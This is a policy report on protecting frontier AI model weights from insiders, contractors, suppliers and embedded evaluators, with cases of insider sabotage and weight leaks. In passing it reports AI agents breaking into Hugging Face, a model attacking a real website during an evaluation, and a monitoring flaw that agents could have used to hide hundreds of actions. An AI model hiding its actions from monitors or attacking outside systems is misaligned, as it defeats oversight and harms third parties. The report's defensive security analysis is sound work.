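A careful spy can pass every check on background and foreign ties, and so can an honest person who later takes a bribe. A developer therefore also has to limit what people can do once they have access. These limits reduce the damage from honest mistakes too, and they don't require anyone to guess who is dishonest.

### A technician's two weeks

Suppose a hardware vendor offers to send a technician for two weeks to replace faulty boards in machines that run a frontier model. No developer appears to have published its procedure for such a visit, so the steps here combine published proposals with ordinary data-centre practice.

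A contractor's repair visit starts with a written request from an employee who will be responsible for her. The request lists the machines, the dates and the reason the data centre's own staff can't do the work. The employee should also ask whether the machines need to hold weights during the repair. If the developer can move the model elsewhere and wipe the drives first, the contractor will have no weights to copy, although she could still leave a hidden device behind.

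Someone other than the manager waiting for the machines then approves her by name. The approval creates her credentials (a badge and a login), which work from the first Monday to the second Friday, only during her shifts and only for the rooms and systems she needs. If the repair overruns, the employee has to ask again, which is a nuisance but makes somebody check that she still needs the access.

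She leaves her phone and laptop in a locker and uses a managed device, a laptop that the developer owns, configures and monitors. (RAND would ban phones and other digital devices near the weights from SL4 upwards.) She may need the vendor's diagnostic software for the repair, so the developer will have to test it before she arrives. The software may also produce a crash report, a copy of what was in a machine's memory when it failed. If the machine was running the model, the report could contain weights, so an employee should inspect it before the vendor gets it. For the same reason, the developer should keep any old part that stores data.

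An escort stays with her throughout. Under the two-person rule that Thiergart and colleagues propose for the most protected rooms, her visit could take up 20 working days of other people's time, which is another reason to move the weights out first.

Cameras, door readers and the laptop record what the contractor does, and the escort notes which parts went in and came out. These logs are of little use if an accomplice can edit them. At SL2, RAND asks for a logging system that can add records but not change them. At SL4, it asks for hardware that enforces this, such as a cable that carries data in only one direction.

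On the second Friday, the badge and login expire automatically. The following Monday, an employee other than her escort checks that the developer has closed all the access it opened for her. The checklist should include active login sessions, accounts in the vendor's support portal, door codes, and any shared password she saw, which the developer should change. Someone also has to inspect the machines. RAND suggests searching for unauthorised devices monthly, but a two-week visitor could install one and remove it between searches.

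### Access before vetting is finished

If machines break before the contractor who repairs them has been fully vetted, she will need provisional access. A workable rule is to give her only the access that would be safe if she were dishonest, until her vetting is complete.

| Worker | Reasonable before vetting ends | Should wait |
|---|---|---|
| Repair technician | Escorted work on wiped machines | Machines that hold weights |
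| Agency engineer | Writing code that an employee reviews and runs | A login to the weight storage |
| Visiting interpretability researcher | Models whose weights are already public | Unreleased weights |
| Evaluation contractor | Planning tests, querying the public model | Unreleased models without safeguards |

Limiting dangerous access to a short period doesn't make it safe, because someone with administrator rights needs only minutes to change a permission or plant a program. The developer should confirm the person's identity before giving even the access in the middle column. If the vetting isn't finished by a set date, provisional access should lapse. Otherwise a busy manager can keep renewing it until the contract ends.

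### Fewer people, for less time

The simplest technical limit is to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. If 1 person in 2,000 is corrupt, a group of 1,000 people has about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one. For 100 people the chance is about 5 per cent, and for 20 it is about 1 per cent.

In 2024, RAND proposed limits on how many people should have each type of access to the weights. At security level 3 (SL3), up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts the output, up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. RAND doesn't explain how it chose these numbers, and some of the experts it interviewed would have preferred far smaller groups.

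RAND also recommends ending standing access, which lasts until someone removes it. At SL3, nobody has permanent permission to access the weights, and people must renew their permissions periodically. This especially suits outside workers, whose jobs already have end dates. A stolen login also stops giving a thief access once the permission expires, though expiry can't prevent misuse before then. In the Mythos Preview case, an expiry date would have made little difference at first, because the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model's release programme.

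### Two approvers

Two-person authorisation requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. At SL3, RAND applies it to changes to sensitive code. Making a full copy of the weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive such as the head of information security.

The benefit depends on whether the approvers are independent. If 1 person in 2,000 is corrupt and neither approver influences the other, the chance that both are corrupt is:

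1/2,000 × 1/2,000 = 1/4,000,000

Now suppose that both come from the same staffing agency, and that a corrupt first approver has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting the second:

1/2,000 × 1/10 = 1/20,000

The pair is now 200 times more likely to be corrupt. The 10 per cent is only an assumption, but friends, relatives and people with the same boss are not independent. At least one approver for any action that could expose weights should be an employee from a different team.

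Both figures are for one fixed pair of approvers. A company with 100 independent approvers has 4,950 possible pairs, and the chance that both members of at least one pair are corrupt is about 1 in 800. With 20 approvers it is about 1 in 21,000. A thief who can choose the second approver can look for a willing one, so the system should assign that approver instead. The government catalogue that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. For operations on weights, Thiergart and colleagues would also require at least one approver to be a weight custodian at the top level, SenL-5, and they propose splitting cryptographic keys so that neither person can act alone.

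The calculations leave out honest approvers who click "yes" without reading the request, and attackers who control two honest people's computers. At SL4, RAND recommends holding any change to the code that controls access to the weights for at least 24 hours, so that colleagues can see it and object. With that delay, an attacker who took over several computers at night could not propose and approve a change before morning.

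### Isolated machines and approved code

When outside workers need to use the weights, a developer can let them do so without giving them a file to copy. RAND describes three ways to do this at SL3.

A contract engineer who improves training could use a small set of functions that the security team has checked. The engineer can send the model inputs and corrections and receive results, but no function returns the weights. A visiting researcher who needs to write unusual experiments could run any code on a machine that limits how much data leaves it. For the most flexible work, people can use the weights freely in a room whose computers have no outside connection, provided that guards stop electronic devices from entering or leaving. RAND thinks this last arrangement is promising but expensive and hard to use for large numbers of people.

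At SL4, the weights are isolated further, on physically separate systems with a few controlled connections. At SL5, they stay on a network with no outside connection, except for copies that serve users. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the isolated weights in Weight Enclaves, each inside a single building. Training one model across several sites might then require moving data between them on encrypted drives, and they concede that such training may be infeasible.

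An isolated machine can still run a malicious program that somebody brings in, so developers also restrict which programs may run. Security software on an ordinary computer blocks programs it recognises as harmful, whereas allowlisting blocks every program that isn't on an approved list. A copying tool on a technician's USB stick would not start, even if nobody had seen it before.

Users can get around a list of approved programs if one of those programs runs whatever they type, so the SL5 Standard doesn't let people type commands freely inside the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could combine several approved operations to get data out, and that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. RAND expected popular machine-learning software to fail a strict review because it depends on so much other code. A developer would have to secure all of that code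 or write its own replacement.

### Capping the data that leaves

Frontier weights are very large, so a developer can slow even an undetected theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them.

The time needed to copy a model's weights is their size divided by the speed of the connection. Weights that fill 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, take about 9 days to copy at 10 megabits a second and about 926 days at 100 kilobits a second. A contractor who copied at the lower rate throughout a 90-day contract would leave with about 97 gigabytes, roughly a tenth of the file.

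A tenth may not be safe, because a thief may need only a compressed or partial copy. The table's figures are based on compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4, and the last row covers designs for which a quarter of the weights would be enough.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At 100 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 terabyte | 9 days | 926 days |
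| All the weights, compressed | 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| A quarter of the compressed weights | 62.5 gigabytes | 14 hours | 58 days |

In the worst case, the 90-day contractor finishes with a month to spare. A technician on a two-week job would get about a quarter of what they needed.

RAND allows for this by advising developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. Its example cap at SL3 is also much stricter, at less than 1 per cent of the weights a year. For a 1-terabyte model, that limits transfers to about 2.5 kilobits a second, so the 90-day contractor would get about 2.5 gigabytes.

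RAND's other example suggests giving each of up to 50 approved researchers 1 gigabyte of output a month. One corrupt researcher would need more than five years to remove 62.5 gigabytes at that rate, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need about five weeks. The developer therefore has to cap total output as well as each person's share.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about caps on the rate at which data can leave a system. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind. At 100 kilobits a second, a system can send out perhaps 2,000 words a second, which is enough for a small research group reading results but not for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results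 inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, for example by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers.

A cap on outbound data does not stop someone from carrying out a drive, so it has to be combined with escorts and searches at the door. It also does not protect a training method that fits in a few lines of code.

### What developers say they use

Anthropic has published the most about these controls. When it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Anthropic said it used more than 100 security controls, including allowlisting and two-person authorisation for access to weights. It described its caps on outbound data as "preliminary". In the accompanying report, Anthropic said it expected the first version of its protections to be imperfect and would keep correcting them.

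OpenAI's June 2024 post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes similar controls. Access to storage holding model weights required approval from several people and expired unless renewed. The research systems could send data only to internet addresses on an approved list. Such a list restricts where data can go but not how much can be sent.

| Measure | What RAND recommended in 2024 | What developers say |
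|---|---|---|
| Fewer people | Limits of 100, 50 and 20 people at SL3 | Meta promised a small core team for high-risk models |
| No standing access | From SL3 | OpenAI says access expires; Anthropic planned the same in 2024 |
| Two-person authorisation | From SL3 | Anthropic and OpenAI say they use it for weights |
| Isolated systems | Dedicated machines at SL3, separate systems at SL4, offline at SL5 | OpenAI describes restricted networks, but not offline storage |
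| Approved code only | From SL4 | Anthropic says it uses allowlisting |
| Capped outbound data | For some access at SL3, for all connections at SL4 | Anthropic says it uses caps |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, draws on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report to add that the company enforces its caps through the network, whereas RAND wants hardware enforcement at SL4. An administrator, possibly one who works for a contractor, could raise a network cap by changing a setting, but someone would have to go to the machine and replace equipment to raise a hardware cap.

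The commentary rates leading developers at roughly SL3 overall. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk posted by FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were just finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3. Both ratings are informal, and a developer could support them by publishing how many people can access its weights and how many of those people are employed by someone else. No developer appears to have done so.

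The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, recommends several of the same measures. Its *Foundational Security Practices* advises companies to avoid permanent credentials, require two or more administrators for critical tasks and keep access records up to date. This advice doesn't show that every member follows it.

### The insider-threat programme

Someone has to read the logs these systems produce. An insider-threat programme brings together the people who each see part of a worker's behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues would include information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security. For outside workers, the group should also include whoever manages the supplier's contract, since that person may be the only one who knows that the worker's job has changed.

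The programme monitors computers and buildings for unusual activity. RAND's warning signs include sudden increases in outgoing data, very long connections and large amounts of output that no human could read. At a data centre, warning signs would also include a badge used at midnight or a visit to a machine that isn't on the work order. Thiergart and colleagues scale the monitoring to the job, from periodic criminal-record and account checks at the lowest levels to close observation of custodians. For people with direct access to weights, RAND suggests copying the programme that checks whether US personnel are reliable enough to work with nuclear weapons.

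Most alerts will concern honest people, because few workers are malicious. An analyst first looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a repair that ran late. If none turns up and the person could do serious harm, the programme should suspend their access before asking them about the alert. Suspension is reversible and need not imply an accusation. The team saves the logs, speaks to the worker and their employer, and then restores or ends access. Someone with authority to suspend access has to be available at night, when the office is empty and theft is most likely.

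A few alerts can justify automatic suspension. One is an alert that someone has opened a fake copy of the weights that the security team planted as bait, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open it. According to RAND, though, many experts think such traps don't work.

Outside workers are harder to monitor than employees. The US government's catalogue of security controls describes personnel records as especially important for detecting insider threats, because some insider crimes often follow disputes with colleagues and lasting resentment. The developer has no such records for an engineer hired through an agency. The agency may have them, but its staff may never see the engineer at work. An evaluator with several clients can also have good reasons to work odd hours, download large amounts of data and contact a competitor, so these are weaker warning signs.

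Colleagues are also less help in spotting warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Colleagues need to know how someone normally behaves to notice a change, and nobody at the data centre knew the technician two weeks ago. Her narrow job helps to make up for this. A researcher may plausibly open hundreds of different files in a month, but the technician has set machines and working hours, so software can flag almost any departure from them.

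### How long detection takes

The case of a former Google engineer, whom a jury convicted in January 2026, shows how slowly a large company can notice an employee taking its files. According to the indictment, he began in May 2022 to copy material from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, turn the notes into PDFs and upload them to a personal account. Google first detected an upload about 19 months later, in early December 2023, while he was in China.

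A Google employee who had copied company files told an investigator there that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google suspended his access on 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. While he was away, another employee had scanned his badge at an American office to make him appear present. A programme that compared door records with his login locations might have detected the mismatch.

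He was an employee and had far more time than most contractors get. A 2025 Ponemon Institute survey found that organisations took an average of 81 days to contain an insider incident. DTEX, a security firm that sells tools for detecting insiders, paid for the survey, which counted careless mistakes as well as theft. But if 81 days is even roughly right, a worker on a 90-day contract could be nearly finished before the company had contained the incident, and the technician would already have left. This is a strong argument for limits that work without detection, such as caps and wiped machines.

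### Accounts that outlive the job

Opexus left one of the Akhter brothers with a working account after firing him, and lost around 96 databases within hours. A forgotten account can also stay open for months. NCS, a Singapore technology company, ended software tester Kandula Nagaraju's contract in late 2022, but his administrator login still worked in January 2023. He used it repeatedly over the next three months, and in March he ran a program that deleted 180 virtual servers. The company put its losses at about S$918,000, and in June 2024 a court sentenced him to two years and eight months in prison.

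A contractor whose account has been closed can sometimes get back in by impersonating someone else. In November 2025 Maxwell Schultz, a former IT contractor, pleaded guilty to attacking a Houston company that had cut off his access in May 2021. He pretended to be another contractor to get a new login, then reset about 2,500 passwords, which locked out staff across the country. The people who issue logins need to know who has just left, and should call a contractor back on a known number before resetting anything.

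A worker can also set up sabotage in advance in case he is dismissed. Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio, planted a program that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The program ran when the company dismissed him in September 2019, and it affected thousands of people. He received a four-year sentence in August 2025. A rule that two people must approve all code might have stopped him if the second person had read the code.

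The developer may not know when an outside worker's job has ended. If the vendor dismisses the technician on Wednesday of her first week, her badge will still work on Thursday unless the vendor tells the developer. Automatic expiry limits this leftover access to a few days. It won't close accounts created outside the normal process, so the final check should search the systems themselves as well as the list of approved accounts.

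### What the controls cost

Tighter access controls slow research. Under RAND's 24-hour rule, an engineer who needed five attempts to fix the code that controls access to the weights would spend at least five days waiting. The speaker in *Security* argued that the extreme separation of information in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tried a version of this separation, requiring staff on one project to check that colleagues belonged to it before discussing it in shared parts of the office. Such rules may prevent people outside a project from hearing about problems they could help solve.

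Monitoring also collects private information. A log of badge scans can show how long someone spends in the toilet, and personnel files can contain medical details. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce the government catalogue's warning that using these files could raise significant privacy concerns, and its advice to involve lawyers. A developer that notifies workers of monitoring must still decide how much to collect. It can collect less by closely monitoring the machines that hold weights and leaving most other systems to ordinary security checks.

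False suspicion is worse for a contractor than for an employee. A suspended employee is usually still paid, but an agency may stop paying a contractor when she stops working, and her contract may end before anyone clears her. The agency may then quietly send someone else to the next job. A developer could reduce the harm by paying for the suspended days and, if it finds nothing wrong, telling the agency so.

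Monitoring can weaken security if staff resent it. Thiel and colleagues, in *Stripped of Agency* (2022), found that monitored workers were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker when they thought their employer treated them fairly. The study covered ordinary misconduct, not espionage, but a resentful technician is also less likely to report a colleague or admit a mistake. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes asking staff what they would need in a more secure workplace, and offering support such as counselling and flexible hours. Employers can easily leave agency workers out of such a survey, although these workers may be the most closely supervised.

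Automatic expiry of access and a proper check of old accounts hardly slow researchers down and reveal almost nothing about anyone's private life. The cases of late removal show how much damage these controls can prevent. A developer should have both working before it asks its staff and contractors to accept closer monitoring.

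## Suppliers, outside evaluators and informal collaborators

A developer can make a repair technician's badge expire on a set date, but only her employer knows whether anyone checked her references or whether she resigned yesterday. For most outside workers, the developer has to rely on another company's contractual promises. That company may rely on a subcontractor, which may rely on a recruiter. Security staff call passing duties along in this way "flow-down".

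### What the US government asks of suppliers

The SL5 Standard builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. One of these controls, PS-7, covers suppliers' staff and appears in *Personnel Security (PS)*, a page from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Under PS-7, an organisation must set and document security requirements for its suppliers' staff, require suppliers to follow them and monitor whether they do. Suppliers must also report when any of their staff who have a badge, login or system privileges transfer or leave. NIST leaves the reporting deadline blank, so an organisation could write in "30 days" and still comply.

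FedRAMP also requires cloud providers to state any nationality requirement for each type of account, or to state that there is none. NIST's notes on PS-7 list firms that provide testing or assessment as external providers, so a developer following the catalogue would apply PS-7 to evaluation vendors as well as staffing agencies.

Another control, SA-21, is called "developer screening", where "developer" means the outside firm that writes the software or makes the equipment, not the AI company that buys it. The buyer requires the firm's staff to hold suitable access authorisations and to pass any further screening the buyer chooses. NIST suggests background checks, clearances, citizenship and nationality as criteria, and a review of who owns the firm. A private company that copied the citizenship criterion could break US discrimination law. But the reason for the control is sound, because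 someone who writes the software that guards the weights could build in a back door without visiting the AI company's office.

NIST recommends PS-7 for all federal systems and SA-21 only for those where a failure would do the most damage. An AI developer has to follow them only if a contract or some other rule requires it. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that developers pass security requirements down to their suppliers' contractors, rank suppliers by how critical they are, and assess them continuously.

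### What OpenAI requires of its suppliers

OpenAI publishes the security terms it puts in its contracts. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) covers suppliers in general. Its *Professional services security measures* (2026) is stricter and covers firms that provide services such as consulting, installation and support. Neither is specifically about people who handle OpenAI's frontier weights, for whom OpenAI may have tougher private terms.

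| Duty | Suppliers in general, June 2025 | Professional services, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming staff | A current list of people with system access | A named staffing plan 15 days before work starts, updated within 24 hours of any change |
| Screening | Background and identity checks | Criminal, job and education checks, sanctions and export lists, and a much stricter identity check |
| Departures | Supplier closes the login within one business day | The same, plus notice within two hours if OpenAI or its customer controls the login |
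| Security incidents | Notice within 48 hours | Notice within 24 hours |
| Subcontractors | Equally strict written terms | Equally strict written terms, and OpenAI's written approval before any access |
| Other clients | No rule | No similar work for another AI lab at the same time, unless OpenAI approves |
| Inspection | During the contract and for a year afterwards | The same |

The stricter identity check may be the most useful change. OpenAI asks for NIST's highest level of identity proofing, or an equivalent it has approved. Under NIST's current rules, that level requires a trained person to meet the worker face to face and record a biometric, such as a fingerprint. A North Korean applicant using an American's documents would find this far harder to pass than a video call. The two-hour notice would also help in the case of the technician whose vendor dismisses her on Wednesday, since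 OpenAI would know before she could return to the data centre on Thursday.

If there is a security incident, the supplier must repay OpenAI's reasonable costs, up to any limit in the contract. OpenAI's examples are notices to customers, call-centre support and credit monitoring, which are the costs of a leak of personal data. A small staffing agency couldn't pay what a frontier model is worth, and a $5 billion claim would deter it little more than a $50 million one, because either would bankrupt it.

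The chain ends with the individual worker, who must accept a duty of confidentiality. The worker may owe that duty only to the supplier, so the developer has good reason to have its own access agreement with anyone who gets a login.

### Where the chain breaks

OpenAI's professional services suppliers must periodically attest that their staffing plans are accurate. Attestations are easy to sign, and the US government's experience with USIS suggests that they can be worth very little. But OpenAI can also ask for the evidence behind them, and a small random sample can be enough to catch a supplier that skipped checks. If a supplier skipped the checks on 10 of its 100 workers, a developer that asked for 10 workers' files would have about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one unchecked worker, and about a 90 per cent chance with 20 files. The developer has to choose the files itself, and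 should call a few of the past employers listed in them in case the supplier invented the paperwork.

A worker can also pass the job to someone else without the supplier's knowledge. Minh Phuong Vong, an American from Maryland, pleaded guilty in 2025 to a fraud in which he got jobs at 13 US companies and let people overseas do the work. The companies paid him more than $970,000. One of them assigned him to a software contract for the Federal Aviation Administration after he had shown his own passport and driving licence. He then installed remote-access software on the company's laptop so that a man in China could do the work under Vong's name.

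Every identity check on Vong would have correctly confirmed who he was. OpenAI requires suppliers to link each privileged action to a named person, but in a case like this the log would have shown the wrong name. A developer has a better chance of catching a shared account if it requires a fingerprint or a physical key at each login, blocks remote-control software, and occasionally makes unscheduled calls to ask workers about their recent work. For work near weights, it can require the person to come to the office.

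High turnover makes late notice of departures more dangerous. Suppose a labelling firm has 200 people on a project and 40 per cent, or 80 people, leave each year. If the firm reports each departure a week late, former workers' logins stay open for a total of 13,440 hours a year, so on average one or two are open at any moment. If the firm reports each departure in two hours and the login is closed immediately, the total falls to 160 hours.

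Even honest suppliers with well-screened staff make mistakes. One example is the breach at Mercor. In another, which OpenAI has described, a misconfigured test environment let a model attack a real website during an evaluation by the testing firm Irregular.

### The Coinbase bribes

No public case shows criminals bribing an AI supplier's staff, but a case at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase is well documented. On 11 May 2025, Coinbase received an email demanding $20 million. The senders had bribed customer-support agents outside the United States to copy customers' details from the systems the agents used at work.

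The theft affected 69,461 people. The criminals got names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. They didn't get passwords or the keys that control customers' money, but they could use the details to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. Coinbase refused to pay the criminals and instead offered a $20 million reward for information about them. It also promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked. It estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each person affected.

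Some of the agents worked in Indore, India, for an outsourcing company called TaskUs. One was caught photographing her screen with her phone, and customers allege in a lawsuit that the criminals paid about $200 a photograph. Coinbase said the breach began in late December 2024. Its monitoring had detected individual agents looking at data they didn't need, and the company had ended their access, but it didn't conclude that they were all part of one campaign until after the ransom email.

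The agents needed customer records to do their jobs, so better permissions would have helped only partly. A phone camera also gets around every control on downloads and USB sticks. A labeller could photograph a developer's grading instructions in an afternoon, although a camera would be useless for stealing weights, because a screen shows perhaps 4 kilobytes of text and a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 million photographs. For suppliers whose staff see material like grading instructions, a ban on phones at the desk is probably more useful than a longer background check.

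### Evaluators inside the building

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models by sending them queries, although some were given early access. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies of the weights saved partway through training).

In 2026 developers began letting evaluators work inside their companies, which is known as embedded evaluation. The argument for it is that querying a finished model can't show what happened during training or how the company uses the model internally. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. With access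 to internal code, documents and some technical staff, they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators, as did OpenAI's Sam Altman. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's", including the chance to watch models in training and speak directly to staff. Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

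On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Access described | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Queries to checkpoints, relevant code and data, training results | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions |
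| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, records of training, tests and monitoring | One training run; a wider study of monitoring is still under discussion |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Selected public and unreleased models, tests and results | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

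For Apollo and METR, "access to checkpoints" seems to mean something narrower than access to weights. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that Apollo can send queries to the checkpoints. METR will sample from them, which means collecting their outputs. Neither description involves handing over a file. Goodfire, by contrast, studies models' internals, so its researchers probably need to run code on machines that hold the weights. Its access is the least clearly described of the four.

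### Checks, devices and secrets

Press accounts of these programmes give little detail on how the companies vet evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team, but does not specify what the company checks before approving them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols, as well as a secure on-site environment.

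The rules on equipment are better documented. During the summer trial, the METR and Redwood researchers worked on site with an escort, using OpenAI devices that CNA reports never left the premises. A hardware technician would face similar restrictions. These protect files well, but they can't stop a researcher from remembering a training method, and evaluators are more likely than most visitors to understand one.

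Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that this is what the companies worry about. Measures under discussion in October included having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. OpenAI's terms for professional services already contain a restriction similar to the second. It makes more sense for a consultant than for METR, whose findings are more useful if it can compare developers. Requiring a pause between assignments, or assigning different people from the same organisation, would protect secrets while interfering less with such comparisons.

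Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can publish. After the summer trial, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Apollo negotiated better terms. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency".

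The rules for conversations with staff are stricter. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, and must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through OpenAI. To publish something an employee said, Apollo must get a formal statement from OpenAI or establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo can say so.

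Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI responded that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

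Most of these limits are defensible as security measures. A six-person team doesn't need to see every internal message to test one claim about a model. But Altman had promised employee-level access, and employees aren't normally restricted to talking with approved colleagues.

### Who may refuse an evaluator

A developer needs some power to refuse access to individual evaluators, because they may see more than most contractors do, and a foreign intelligence service could plant someone in a small research group more easily than in a frontier company. But the developer could also use this power to keep out the people best at finding its mistakes, citing "security" without having to explain.

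A developer might not even need to refuse anyone, because an evaluation group that wants to be invited back may choose agreeable people and soften its reports. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided. METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but Reuters reports that they admitted the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They deserve credit for admitting this, and less candid evaluators may feel the same pressure.

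Funding also raises questions about evaluators' independence. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government funds in the long term. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports on a public letter in which more than 100 researchers ask that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

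International weapons inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposes each inspector to the country concerned, which can object. If repeated objections get in the way of inspections, the agency's head can take the matter to its board. This doesn't always prevent abuse. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors, and the IAEA said it had lost about a third of its most experienced inspectors for that country. The Chemical Weapons Convention adds a useful limit on when countries can object. A country can reject names on the general list of inspectors, but it can't remove anyone from the team for a particular inspection once it has notice of that inspection.

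AI developers could adopt something similar without waiting for a law. An evaluation group would submit a pool of names each year, and the developer would have 30 days to object in writing on grounds of security or a conflict of interest. The group would then choose its team from the remaining names. It could also publish the number of refusals, so that outsiders could distinguish an unremarkable rate, such as one in twenty, from one that would be hard to explain, such as nine in twenty.

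A neutral vetting body would go further by investigating evaluators and telling the developer only whether each person had passed. Evaluators wouldn't have to show their debts and foreign contacts to the company they were assessing, one check could serve several developers, and a person who failed could appeal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run it, since the discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have had the center license auditing firms. But a government body might exclude the government's critics, and a body funded by developers would depend on the companies it was meant to be independent of. Either kind of body would also be unable to judge every conflict of interest specific to one developer, such as an evaluator whose husband works for a rival, so the developer would still need a narrow right to object.

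Until such a body exists, access controls reduce how much anyone needs to trust the individual. OpenAI has fairly weak security grounds for rejecting an evaluator who queries a checkpoint from a locked-down machine in its office, and stronger grounds for rejecting someone who will run their own code alongside the weights.

### Two leaks from trusted users

Developers used to simply send their weights to people they trusted. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta offered the weights for non-commercial research and decided case by case which researchers at universities, companies, governments and civil society groups could have them.

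About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the LLaMA weights on the message board 4chan. With BitTorrent, everyone who downloads a file also helps to distribute it. Meta had copies taken down from some sites, but others kept circulating. Within weeks, hobbyists had adapted the smallest model to run on a laptop. No one appears to have publicly identified the person who leaked the weights.

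Meta's approval process seems to have considered mainly who applicants were and why they wanted the model. It couldn't control what they did with the model once it was on their own computers. By July 2023 Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for access, far more than any company could vet properly. That month it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, which made the approval process largely irrelevant.

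In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Within days, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 and given to a few customers so that they could start work quickly.

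Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file. Giving each customer a differently marked copy can show whose copy leaked and may deter people who know about the marks, but it can't undo a leak. Mensch seemed resigned to this, and left a comment on the model's page suggesting that the poster might consider crediting Mistral.

Neither model was as dangerous as the frontier models of 2026, and the leaks seem to have done little harm. But in both cases the developer had approved an organisation or a research purpose and then lost control of what one person did with a copy. A longer form or a stricter contract would probably not have prevented that.

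### What researchers get now

Most academics who study a closed frontier model now get query access. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give researchers free credits to query their models. Researchers who need to see a model's internals generally use one whose weights are public. Anthropic's safety research fellows have also mainly worked with public models and ordinary query access, even though Anthropic funds and supervises them.

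| Form of access | What the researcher can study | What they could take away |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Behaviour | Answers, possibly enough to train an imitation |
| Public weights | Everything about an already public model | Nothing secret |
| Approved remote tools | Selected internals | Results, and some information about the weights |
| A secure room | Nearly anything the developer allows | What they remember |
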